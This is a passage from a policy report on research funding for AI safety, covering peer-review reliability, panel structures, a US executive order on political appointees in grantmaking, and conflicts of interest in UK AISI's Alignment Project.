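All 25 applications had won funding, so they came from roughly the top 18%. This weakens the case of critics who have cited the result as proof that peer review is arbitrary. Leaving out every weak proposal removes most of the differences between proposals, but reviewers disagree as much as before, so reliability falls. Erosheva and colleagues showed this with their own data. The reliability of NIH scores was 0.34 across all applications, but fell to zero when they kept only the top-scoring two-thirds or fewer.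 They also showed that with two or three reviewers per proposal, standard methods can estimate reliability as exactly zero when it is actually higher.

Their demonstration probably exaggerates the effect somewhat. They picked the top proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which removes more of the differences between proposals than Pier's selection did. Pier's team had new reviewers score applications that earlier NIH panels had chosen. If those panels had identified the top 18% perfectly, a reliability of 0.34 would fall to about 0.10 among the chosen applications. If the panels were only as reliable as the average of three reviewers' scores, it would fall to about 0.21. Pier's interval includes 0.10 but not 0.21. The absence of weak proposals therefore explains much of Pier's result, but perhaps not all of it.

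Low agreement among good proposals is a problem for funders, even if it isn't evidence about peer review as a whole, because a competitive call has to draw its funding line among good proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, Gallo and colleagues (2016) found that two reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best. Part of this gap arises because the unfundable side covered three-quarters of the scale, so two low scores could differ widely without crossing the threshold.

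Boudreau (2026) reaches a similar view in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, based on 52 published experiments on peer review at journals, conferences and funders. He concludes that peer review filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work, and rejects the idea that it is highly ineffective. If this holds for the Alignment Project, choosing the final 60 from 101 proposals would have been harder than rejecting the weakest expressions of interest. However, the panel had full proposals to read, which may have revealed differences that the 1,200-word expressions of interest could not.

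### Do high scores predict better research?

Even perfect agreement among reviewers wouldn't show that their scores are useful, because they could all be wrong. Two studies of the same NIH grants seem to conflict on whether scores predict results.

Li and Agha (2015), whose paper is the basis of Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, studied 137,215 research grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared each application's percentile score, where lower is better, with the papers, citations and patents that followed. They controlled for the field, the year, and the applicant's earlier publications, grants, career stage and institution, so that the comparison would not just measure reviewers' ability to recognise successful scientists.

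Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The link was stronger for the most influential work: these grants produced 22% fewer papers in the top 0.1% by citations. Reviewers therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' CVs. But their scores did not help predict which grants would lead to rarely cited papers.

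*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score only 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

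Li and Agha's study covered a wider range of scores than Fang and colleagues' did, including some quite poor ones, which makes a relationship easier to detect. Fang and colleagues found a clear advantage in citations only for scores of 2 or better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that this advantage could partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists tend to attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's controls for past success reduce this problem but can't remove it.

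More importantly, the studies address different questions. Li and Agha asked how much average results change with the score, while Fang and colleagues asked how well a score predicts the result of a single grant. The average grant in Li and Agha's data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. An effect of this size explains under 1% of the variation between grants, which is close to what Fang and colleagues found, so both results can be true of the same grants.

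Fang and colleagues' conclusion that NIH might as well choose at random among applications in the top 20% looks too strong given their own data. Their fitted line falls by 9.6 citations for each percentile point, or nearly 100 citations between the 5th and 15th percentiles, though the very best scores account for some of that slope. A funder with hundreds of grants benefits from a better average even if it can't predict which grants will succeed, but a funder with only eight can rely on this much less.

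### The missing results of rejected proposals

Both studies cover only grants that NIH funded, so neither shows what the rejected projects would have achieved. Lindner and Nakamura argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that such studies can't settle whether peer review works. Both worked at the NIH centre that manages most of the agency's reviews, so they had a reason to defend the process, but their argument doesn't depend on their impartiality.

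A test for choosing trainee pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with finishing training across all candidates, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. A school that admitted only this top group and then checked its records would have thought the test almost useless. NIH data have the same problem, since 97% of the new grants that NIH funded in 2007 and 2008 had scores in the top 30%.

The few low-scoring applications that win funding are also unusual, because NIH staff pick them out and often negotiate changes to the budget and plan. About 15% of the awards in Lindner and Nakamura's data went to applications that would have lost on scores alone. Li and Agha found a sign of this selection among the 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, where those with the worst scores received more citations. If staff choose only the most promising low-scoring applications, data on funded grants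 will understate how well scores predict results.

UKRI has begun to give researchers data on applications it rejected as well as those it funded. Its *Data for Metascience Successful Projects* lists a project led by Rosa Filgueira that follows both groups, and another, by Robert de Vries and colleagues, on how the consistency of reviews varies between disciplines and affects decisions. Following rejected applicants is an improvement, but many will drop the project or find other money, and those who find it are probably the stronger applicants. The cleanest test would be to fund a few proposals at random from across the range of scores and compare their results. Funders are reluctant to pay for proposals that their reviewers consider bad, but they could start with those just below the funding line.

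### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Random assignment matters because funders normally match reviewers to proposals, in which case a low score from a specialist might only mean that specialists receive weaker proposals.

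Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the problems, so two equally good proposals can get different scores depending on who reviews them. A proposal on a popular topic, where specialists are easy to find, would be at a disadvantage against one on an obscure topic that only outsiders could review. A funder could reduce this effect by giving every proposal the same mix of close and distant reviewers.

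Reviewers may be right to give novel proposals low scores, since untested ideas fail more often. The experiment doesn't show how the low-scoring projects would have turned out. Li and Agha found that funded proposals with better scores tended to produce more of the most-cited papers, which is some evidence against the idea that reviewers miss important work. However, their data exclude any novel proposals that reviewers rejected, and a highly cited paper isn't necessarily novel.

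The Alignment Project made innovation one of its five criteria, which may offset reviewers' caution. It also required proposals to be feasible, and a reviewer who is uneasy about a new method can easily give it a low feasibility score instead. AISI could check whether this happens often by comparing feasibility scores for the most and least innovative proposals, though some difference would be reasonable because new methods are riskier.

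### What carries over to AI safety

The arithmetic of averaging applies to any call where reviewers judge independently and their disagreements are unrelated. It's harder to know what reliability to assume for AI safety. The closest case is the AI fellowships, whose reliability of about 0.18 is at the bottom of the range for other fields. UKRI used applicants as reviewers for the fellowships partly because the subject was too new to have many established researchers. AI safety has a similar shortage, but one call is too little to show whether scores are less reliable in young fields, especially when the reviewers were early-career researchers.

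AI safety experts also disagree about which lines of research matter, and adding reviewers won't necessarily average out that disagreement. Suppose half of the experts think interpretability is essential and the other half think it will come too late to help. Suppose also that 20% of the variation in scores comes from quality that both groups recognise, 20% from each group's view of the research agenda, and 60% from individual disagreement. Nine reviewers from one group would then have a reliability of 0.86, which looks excellent, but their average scores would correlate at only 0.43 with those of nine reviewers from the other group.

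In such a field, the choice of reviewers is partly a choice of research agenda. High reliability may only mean that a funder has recruited people who think alike. Mixing the groups gives a fairer average, but it can favour proposals that nobody dislikes over those that half the experts consider vital. The funder would do better to decide openly how much money each agenda should get, and then have reviewers who understand that agenda compare the proposals within it. AISI's published research priorities are a step in this direction, although they don't include how the money is divided.

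Finally, citations are a much worse measure of success for AI safety than for biomedicine, and they have serious faults even there. Lindner and Nakamura note that scientists often cite papers because they support an argument, and that even highly cited results can be wrong. A safety project could succeed by showing that a popular safeguard fails, or by giving one company a test to use privately, and receive few citations either way. Work that helps people build more powerful models could receive thousands. Citations also take years to accumulate. Li and Agha counted papers for five years after each award, and in that time the AI systems a safety project studied may have gone out of use.

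Funders could instead ask independent experts who have not seen the original scores, a year or two after a project ends, whether anyone has used its results and whether they changed what a developer or regulator did. These judgements would be subjective too. AISI announced its first Alignment Project awards only in February 2026, so it is too early to judge most of the results. But AISI could already work out how far its reviewers agreed, if it kept their individual scores. It should include the rejected expressions of interest, because its reviewers would look less reliable than they were if it used only the 101 shortlisted proposals.

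## What multi-stakeholder panels do and who takes the final decision

Funders rarely choose proposals on individual reviewers' scores alone. Most pass the scores to a panel that meets to compare the proposals, and someone with authority over the money then acts on its conclusion. That conclusion is binding in some calls for proposals and only advisory in others, where the panel's membership matters much less.

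### Five jobs for a panel

Funders use the word "panel" for groups that do quite different work. A panel may have one or more of these jobs:

- It can score proposals, marking each one against the published criteria.
- It can moderate, which means reconciling the scores that earlier reviewers gave, for example when one of them has misread the method.
- It can rank the proposals, so that the funder knows where to draw the funding line.
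- It can balance the portfolio, looking at the likely winners as a group so that they don't all depend on the same idea.
- It can advise an official, who is free to choose differently.

Funding the highest-ranked proposals can conflict with balancing the portfolio. Suppose a funder can afford three projects, and the three top-ranked proposals all rely on one new interpretability method. There is a 50% chance that the method works, in which case all three projects succeed. The next three proposals use unrelated methods with a 40% chance each. The top three will produce 1.5 successes on average, against 1.2 for the others, but they also have a 50% chance of producing none, against 22%. A programme that needs at least one success should therefore fund the lower-ranked group, but a panel asked only to rank proposals would recommend the top three.

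In the US Defense Department's Congressionally Directed Medical Research Programs, one panel scores each proposal on its merits, and a separate panel compares the strongest ones and recommends a balanced set. This separation makes it easier to see why a high-scoring proposal lost.

### The UK panels

An expert panel assessed the 82 shortlisted applications for the Systemic Safety Grants. According to UK AISI, the panel judged merit and potential impact, and AISI then made the final selection. Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, chaired the panel. She is also a member of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the part of UKRI that led the evaluation with Innovate UK.

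How much power this left AISI depends on what the panel handed over, which the announcement doesn't explain. If the panel ranked all 82 and AISI took the top 20, the panel in effect decided. If it passed on 40 proposals as good enough to fund, AISI rejected half of them on its own judgement. The 20 projects fall under seven headings and have 16 different lead organisations, none with more than three projects, but a call on such a broad subject might well have produced a similar spread without anyone aiming for balance.

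The Alignment Project divided the selection work between at least two bodies. In a document for applicants, the AI Security Institute said that a "formal assessment panel" would make recommendations and a "Selection Board Panel" would decide. But according to a webinar answer in the same document, a "review committee" makes the final decision. When the institute announced the winners, it credited "expert reviewers and a moderation board".

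These are probably different names for the same two groups, but the names suggest different jobs. A moderation board reconciles scores, while a selection board chooses projects and can pass over a high-scoring one. A rejected applicant can't tell which of these the board did. When asked how the selection board would balance projects with immediate impact against longer-term ones, AISI said it would consider both and favour neither. This suggests the board had no quotas for the two kinds of project, but it may have balanced the portfolio in other ways.

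Some of the coalition's funders could also apply their own scoring, and each funding agreement is between the host organisation and whichever funders pay for the project. A project may therefore have needed both the board's approval and a willing funder. AISI hasn't explained what would happen if the board approved a project that no funder wanted. Canada's contribution was restricted to research in Canada, so a Canadian proposal just below the funding line could have won ahead of a slightly better one from elsewhere.

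AISI kept Research Sponsors off the assessment panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since someone who has coached an applicant for weeks will probably want that applicant to win. But this means the panel loses the person who knows the proposal best. It could recover much of this knowledge by asking the Sponsor to answer factual questions in writing.

### The Indian committees

A multi-stakeholder panel draws its members from several sectors, such as universities, industry, government and civil society. India's second Safe and Trusted AI call used a multi-stakeholder committee "to provide technical expertise" for the evaluation, according to the Press Information Bureau. That wording best fits an advisory role, but the announcement doesn't specify whether the committee scored or ranked the proposals, or who approved the five winners. It also doesn't name the members or their sectors.

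The committee probably did not read every proposal closely. The later stress-testing call allowed forms of 15 to 20 pages. If the second call's proposals were as long, 400 of them would come to at least 6,000 pages. Either the members divided the proposals among themselves or officials screened them first.

IndiaAI gave slightly more detail in the stress-testing call. A "multi-disciplinary committee of experts" evaluates the expressions of interest and may ask shortlisted applicants to present their solutions. This committee isn't necessarily multi-stakeholder, since it could consist entirely of professors from different fields. Proposals from academic institutions also go to "other proposal Review Committees for approval", which the call doesn't describe. The grant conditions refer to the project "as approved by IndiaAI", so the agency probably makes the final decision.

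| Call | Who assesses full or shortlisted proposals | The panel's apparent job | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | Panel under Siân John | Assess and advise | AISI |
| Alignment Project | Assessment panel | Assess and recommend | Selection board, with funders able to add their own scoring |
| India, second call | Multi-stakeholder committee | Give technical advice | Not announced |
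| India, stress-testing call | Multi-disciplinary committee | Evaluate and hear presentations | Probably IndiaAI |
| AI Forge | Governing council | Hear pitches and choose | Governing council |

### Arguments for mixed panels

People who use AI systems, or could be harmed by them, know things that researchers don't. One Systemic Safety grant went to a project on overseeing language models in clinical work. A machine-learning researcher can judge whether the project's method is sound, but a hospital manager is better placed to judge whether busy staff would use the result, which AISI considers under its actionability criterion.

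Medical research funders have the most experience of having patients review proposals alongside scientists. The US Defense Department's breast cancer programme has long given patients and their advocates votes on its review panels. *Quantitative impact of including consumers in the scientific review of breast cancer research proposals* (Andejeski, Bisceglio and colleagues, 2002) compared the panels' scores with and without those votes and found little difference for most proposals. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US funder of research comparing treatments, also uses patients and other non-scientists as reviewers. *Engaging Patients and Stakeholders in Research Proposal Review* (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014) found that scientists' and non-scientists' scores moved closer together after the groups met.

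These results suggest that lay members neither damage the scientific judgement nor do much to change which proposals win. Patients may have agreed with the scientists or deferred to them. A single member also has limited influence on an average score. On a ten-person panel that averages scores from 1 to 5, one member who switches from the lowest mark to the highest moves the average by 0.4, which can change the result only for proposals near the funding line. Lay members may also matter in ways that scores don't capture, for example by making applicants think about patients before they apply.

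Mixed panels may also make decisions more legitimate, because people who will live with a technology can reasonably claim a say in which of its risks the public pays to study. There is little direct evidence that mixed panels increase trust, and they seem unlikely to do so if their members are anonymous.

A third advantage is that members from different fields can offset the preferences of any one discipline. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. This supports adding outsiders to a panel of specialists, but not replacing the specialists. In the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, by contrast, evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. Perhaps specialists notice more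 faults but also want their own field to get the money, and which effect is stronger varies between funding calls.

### Arguments against them

Not every member of a mixed panel can judge every criterion. The Alignment Project funded work in learning theory, and few people from a charity or a regulator could tell whether a proposed proof is likely to work. If those members must score feasibility, they will probably copy the specialists or reward clear writing. A funder could avoid this by having specialists score feasibility and innovation, users score actionability, and both groups score relevance. The Indian and UK documents don't mention dividing the criteria this way.

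Some members may also use their seat to argue for their own sector. Li's results make this plausible, although they concern scientific fields rather than sectors. Such advocacy would be hard to detect, as India's second call shows. Of the five winning projects, one pairs a company with a public institute, another pairs an institute with a state forensic service, a third went to two civil society organisations, and the other two went to public institutes alone. Members trading favours could produce this pattern, but so could an honest attempt at balance or a criterion that rewards collaboration.

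A few confident people can dominate a meeting. Roumbanis (2017), in *Academic judgments under uncertainty*, watched ten Swedish Research Council panels and described how members anchored on early scores as they looked for consensus. All of those panels assessed science and engineering proposals, and their members had broadly similar training. The effect could well be stronger when only one panel member understands the mathematics.

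### What discussion does to scores

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *"Your comments are meaner than your score"*, compared four mock NIH panels that assessed the same pool of applications and, like real panels, met to discuss them. After discussion, agreement rose within panels but fell between them.

Discussion can make a panel more confident in its result while making another panel less likely to reach the same one. Averaging three NIH reviewers' independent scores raises reliability from 0.34, the figure for a single reviewer, to 0.61. If all three adopt the first speaker's score during discussion, they agree perfectly, but reliability falls back to 0.34 because the score reflects only one person's opinion. Real discussion is rarely this bad, since members also correct each other's mistakes.

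Fogelholm, Leppinen and colleagues (2012) tested whether discussion makes reviews of real proposals more reliable in *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 proposals. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement, agreement between the panels was 0.23, both after discussion and when the researchers averaged the reviewers' original scores instead. The study was small and its estimates are imprecise, so discussion may still have a modest benefit or harm. But a funder that convenes experts for two days should want better evidence that the meeting improves its choices.

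Agreement between panels doesn't show that they are right. Discussion might help a panel notice that an experiment has already been done or that a dataset doesn't exist, and that panel should then disagree with one that doesn't know this. No study described here shows whether the projects that panels moved up after discussion did better than those they moved down.

Funders can keep most of the benefit with little effort. Members should score proposals privately before and after they meet, and the chair should use the meeting to discuss proposals with widely differing scores, first asking members to point out factual errors. In a future round, AISI could also have two panels assess the same 30 or so proposals. If the panels chose very different winners, the final choice would depend heavily on which panel assessed an applicant.

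### Leaving the choice to one official

Some agencies don't use a committee to choose projects. ARIA, like DARPA before it, hires experts in a field as programme directors, who each design a programme and largely choose its projects. They can take outside advice, but they don't have to fund the proposals with the highest average scores.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a large bet on mathematical verification, which some AI safety researchers consider vital and others think is unlikely to work for systems as complicated as today's. A mixed panel with the same £59 million would probably have spread it over many approaches, much as AISI did with its 60 Alignment Project awards. The UK now has both a spread of small grants and one concentrated bet, which seems better than either alone because experts disagree about which research matters.

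The evidence on whether officials choose well is mixed. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2018) studied ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, and found that its programme directors tended to favour proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. A proposal with scores of 5, 5 and 1 could beat one with three 4s, despite its lower average. An agency should want this if it is looking for a few big successes and can tolerate many failures.

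Ginther and Heggeness (2020) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Administrative discretion in scientific funding*. They studied NIH fellowships for early-career researchers, where staff can depart from the reviewers' order, and found that reviewers' recommendations predicted later research success better than staff discretion did. This finding and the ARPA-E one could both hold, because NIH staff were choosing people within a scheme that already had a ranking, while ARPA-E's directors had designed the programmes themselves and went on to manage the projects. Together, the findings suggest that discretion works best when the official knows the field closely and has a clear aim that average scores don't capture.

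A single decision-maker also makes it clear whom to hold responsible. But that person's blind spots and friendships affect every award, and an applicant whose approach the director dislikes cannot turn to anyone else within the programme. Fixed terms for directors help, as does having several directors with different views.

### Political appointees in US grant decisions

The US government has moved towards a different kind of individual discretion. On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires each agency head to name a senior political appointee to set up a review of funding announcements and discretionary grants. Before an agency issues an award, its review panel or programme office must discuss the applications with an appointee or someone the appointee designates.

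Under the order, appointees must use their "independent judgment" and may not routinely defer to anyone's recommendations. Awards must, where applicable, advance the president's policy priorities. Agencies may still use peer review as long as it is advisory. For scientific grants, the order requires review by only one expert in the field, who can be the agency's own programme officer.

Peer review was already advisory in one sense, since NIH staff could fund some applications ahead of others with better scores. The order changes who makes the exceptions and on what grounds. Unlike an ARIA programme director, who has authority because of expertise in the field, an appointee has it because of a connection to an elected president.

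There is a reasonable case for some political control. Voters can remove a president but not a review panel, and the public may want research that scientists find dull. Some of the order's complaints are also common among researchers, including that complicated applications favour institutions that can afford professional help. The order directs agencies to fund a broad range of recipients and to value rigour above prestige. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, later proposed rules to carry out the order. A spokesman said the rules would bring transparency and make sure money was spent wisely (Nilsen and Freedman, 2026, *Researchers say this new Trump rule could destroy American science*).

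But an elected government can set priorities without choosing individual winners. It can approve the call for proposals, publish its priorities and let experts find the best proposals. The order already gives appointees power over funding announcements. Control over individual awards adds much less democratic accountability, because hardly any voter will hear about them, and it makes favouritism easier. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026), an appointee could block an application to punish the applicant and claim that it was a poor fit with the president's priorities. The think tank strongly opposes the policy, but the order offers little protection against such abuse. It guarantees applicants no particular level of review beyond what other laws require and creates no right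 that they could enforce in court.

Some AI safety research would be harder to fund. The order's examples of wasteful spending include NSF grants for what it calls AI-powered censorship tools, so a proposal on detecting misinformation, which AISI has funded through the Systemic Safety Grants, could struggle. According to Nilsen and Freedman, OMB's proposal would also ban research on diversity and gender and stop federally funded international collaborations. India's project on gender bias in agricultural language models would probably be impossible to fund under such a rule.

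### Where the US rules stand

The order took effect in 2025. OMB's proposed rule to write it into regulation, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), appeared on 29 May, but Congress has temporarily blocked it. AABB's *OMB Proposes Major Changes to Federal Grant-making Rules* (2026) explains that the rule would turn the government-wide framework for grants from guidance into binding rules. Senior appointees would have to sign off on all funding proposals, according to Jenner & Block's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules*.

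The public response was large, but counts differ. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reported almost half a million responses in July, while Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reported at least 164,000 in November. One possible reason is that officials often count identical form letters only once.

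In September, Congress barred OMB from finalising its proposed grants rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. The ban is section 157 of a temporary funding law, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal by the biologists' association AIBS. That law is about to expire, and OMB has asked for an extension of temporary funding to 31 March (Akin, *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps*, 2026). An extension that only changed the date would presumably keep the ban, but Congress could also drop it. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House spending committee, insists that any final deal block the rule (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026).

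In a letter described by Inside Higher Ed, more than 100 organisations told Congress that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules similar to OMB's, and that NASA and three other departments had sought to add parts of OMB's proposed rule to their policies. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF has since backed down, though according to AIBS it removed only the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal. The executive order still applies to NSF.

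The White House also considered going further at NIH by having a board decide on grants unanimously, with the NIH director and OMB's director among its members, according to Reuters' *Trump seeks to bring US health-research funding under his control* (2026), which cites Politico. Either director could then have vetoed any grant, however highly scientists had rated it. Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026) reports that the White House dropped the plan within days, after senators who oversee spending objected. *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026) notes that the plan could still return in another form.

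The main court rulings so far concern cancelled grants rather than the choice of new ones. In July 2026, in New Jersey v. OMB, Judge Indira Talwani held that agencies can't end an award because of priorities they adopted after making it. The plaintiffs included 20 states (E&E News' *Judge rules OMB can't retroactively nix grants based on new rules*), and an appeal was expected (Feldesman's *Court Ruling Limits Agencies' Power To End Grants Based on Changing Priorities*, 2026). On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear Trump v. Thakur, which left in place an injunction against terminating grants under two earlier orders on diversity programmes (Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review*, 2026). Neither decision settles whether an appointee may reject a proposal that reviewers ranked first.

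In a September lawsuit, researchers accuse NIH of screening grants and applications for 235 disfavoured terms and systematically rejecting applications that contain them, according to Truthout's *Don't Be Fooled*. If the court finds that NIH did this and that it was unlawful, the ruling could limit agencies' use of political criteria when choosing new projects.

For AI safety researchers, the order matters most in NSF's general calls, which award ordinary grants. It is less clear how the order applies to AI Forge, because a nonprofit pays its winners through subcontracts. The order covers grants, cooperative agreements and similar assistance, but its definition doesn't mention procurement contracts, so an appointee's role would depend on the type of agreement that provides the money.

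## Conflicts of interest in a small field with company funders

A conflict of interest is a tie between an assessor or funder and an applicant that could sway the judgement, or appear to. Expert panellists can have outside loyalties, just as political appointees can. A panellist may have trained an applicant, or own shares in a company whose product the project would test.

Such ties are hard to avoid in AI safety because the field has few experts. Many of them work for AI companies, and those who don't have often worked for one before. UK AISI, for example, advertises that its technical staff of over 100 includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few donors also support much of the field. Schmidt Sciences runs its own call for safety research and also backs the Alignment Project, so a reviewer and an applicant could easily both depend on its grants.

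Other small fields have the same problem. *NIH's management of conflict of interest* (Spotila, 2017) described an NIH panel on ME (chronic fatigue syndrome). Several members had published with applicants or collaborated with them, and one worked at the same institution as an applicant.

### The standard remedies and what they cost

The mildest remedy is to have reviewers declare their conflicts. Under UKRI's *Declaration of interests*, a reviewer first sees a summary of the application and the applicants' names, and must declare any conflict before agreeing to review. Conflicts include having helped to prepare the application, holding even an honorary post at the applicant's organisation, earning more than £5,000 a year from it, and owning shares in a company that the application names. Applicants can also name people who have conflicts, and UKRI then avoids using them as reviewers where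 feasible.

Requiring people to declare their ties does not by itself exclude experts, because UKRI may decide that a tie is harmless and let the person continue. But it relies on people noticing and admitting their own ties. The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), part of UKRI, makes it harder to stay silent about a tie by asking each panel member to state that they have no conflict. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), in its *Panel guidance and protocols*, asks members to consider whether a member of the public who knew the facts might reasonably think that private or commercial gain could influence them.

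The usual next step is recusal, in which the member leaves the room while the others discuss the affected proposal. UKRI also withholds the other reviewers' comments on it from that member. Recusal often removes the person who understands the proposal best. STFC's *Peer reviews* therefore makes an exception for members whose only conflict is working at the applicant's organisation. They can stay if the panel couldn't otherwise make a proper scientific judgement and they don't plan to work on the project.

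Recusal doesn't completely remove a conflict of interest, because proposals compete for the same money. Suppose a funder can afford 60 proposals and a panel member's colleague submitted the one ranked 61st. The member can leave the room while the panel discusses that proposal and still help the colleague by giving the 60th-ranked proposal a lower score.

Excluding the member from the whole call prevents this. For NIH contracts, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) generally bars anyone with a real conflict over one proposal from reviewing any proposal submitted for the same request. The director can make an exception if nobody else has essential expertise, and the current Code of Federal Regulations (2025) keeps that exception. According to NIH, conflicts that bar a reviewer from a contract review include working for the bidder and having been a collaborator in the past three years.

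In a small field, excluding experts from a whole call because of a tie to one proposal would rule out most of them. Suppose each expert has a 2% chance of a tie to any one proposal, and the ties are independent. With 101 full proposals, the number in the Alignment Project's first round, 87% of experts would have at least one tie and be excluded. Under a recusal rule, each expert would instead sit out about two proposals on average. In practice, some experts have many more ties than others, so more than 13% would probably remain eligible, but they would tend to be the experts with the least contact with the field.

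For grants, NIH's *Conflict of Interest in Peer Review* describes the less wasteful option of moving the application to another panel. This keeps the expert and removes the conflict, but it requires a second panel that can judge the work.

The remaining remedy is to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields or other countries. A cryptographer with no ties to AI safety could assess the mathematics in a proposal about verifying AI systems, but might not know that three groups have already tried the idea. Reviewers recruited from other funders' panels may have already judged the same application. The medical charity Wellcome treats this as a conflict in its *Conflicts of interest policy*, since one person's low opinion would then count against the applicant twice. This could happen often in AI safety because there are so few funders and experts.

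### Are reviewers with ties worth keeping?

Strictly excluding reviewers with ties to an applicant makes sense only if the harm from those ties outweighs the benefit of the reviewers' expertise. The best evidence is Li's study of NIH reviewers, which covered about 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Applicants often publish their preliminary results whether or not they receive funding, so Li could estimate the quality of both rejected and funded applications.

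Li tested for favouritism at the NIH by comparing applicants who had the same total number of close reviewers on a panel. Some of those reviewers were permanent panel members, who have more influence than temporary ones. Applicants with more permanent members among their close reviewers did better. Influence is the likely reason, since the applicants' work was probably of similar interest to the panel. However, panels were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when the applicants were close to their members. Li estimated that ending these ties would lower the quality of the research NIH supports by 2 to 3%, measured by later publications and citations.

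This is a good argument against excluding people for working on the same subject as an applicant. It doesn't show that employers or business partners make good reviewers, because NIH's ordinary conflict rules already applied to the reviewers in the study. Citing someone's paper is also a much weaker tie than owning shares in their company.

The case for keeping reviewers with ties to the applicant also depends on how many other reviewers are available. In the invented example below, reviewers without ties are unbiased, but their scores typically miss a proposal's true quality by 1 point. Reviewers with ties make smaller random errors, typically 0.6 points, but all favour the applicant by 0.5 points.

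| Reviewers per proposal | Typical error of the average, no ties | Typical error of the average, with ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

A single reviewer with ties judges proposals better than a single reviewer without them. Panels of three do about equally well with or without ties, and at nine the panel without ties is clearly better, because averaging reduces random errors but not a bias that every reviewer shares. A funder that can find nine competent outsiders should therefore exclude people with ties. A funder that can find only one may do better to keep people with ties and correct for their bias.

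Company employees are a special case because their financial interest can extend to many proposals. UKRI considers an assessor conflicted if their organisation may benefit financially, even indirectly, from the decision. On a strict reading, this would stop AI company staff from assessing most alignment research, since their employers hope to use the results. A more practical rule would bar these employees from scoring projects that test their employer's products or compete with its research, but let them answer factual questions, such as whether a method has already failed.

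### The Alignment Project's Sponsors and advisers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards. Its guidance and public answers don't define a conflict or explain when an assessor must step aside. AISI may well have had internal rules, but applicants couldn't check them.

AISI's clearest published safeguard is keeping Research Sponsors off the final panel. This matches UKRI's policy, which treats anyone who has helped with an application as conflicted. But Sponsors also chose the shortlist, which eliminated about seven in eight of the 800 applicants. A Sponsor could have had more influence over a former colleague's application at that stage than with one vote on the panel, so conflict rules matter most during shortlisting.

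Sponsors are involved again after the award, usually through monthly calls with the grantee. A Sponsor who shortlisted a project and helped design it may be slow to conclude it is failing. AISI could address this with little extra work by having someone else on its team assess the final report.

The project also has an expert advisory board, which includes Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. UK AISI named Bengio as LawZero's founder when it announced the award, and the UK government listed him among the seven advisers in a separate release, so both ties are public.

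The published descriptions don't give the advisory board a role in choosing which proposals to fund. UK AISI says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and its *How to apply* page adds that they may support funded projects. The government's release describes the project as "led by" the board but doesn't mention selection. AISI's account of the selection process mentions Research Sponsors, an assessment panel, a selection board and the funders, but not the advisers.

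Bengio would have needed to recuse himself only if the board's advisers assessed applications. In that case, UKRI's rules would have required him to withdraw from assessing LawZero's application, but AISI has published no recusal rule for the board. There is no public evidence that he influenced the award.

The award is also weak evidence of influence. If each of the seven advisers had a tie to a different application, and each application had the average 7.5% chance of success, there would be a 42% chance that at least one won even if the advisers had no influence. With two applications each, the chance would be 66%. Advisers' organisations are probably stronger than average, which would raise both figures. A funder that recruits leading researchers as advisers should therefore expect to fund some of their organisations.

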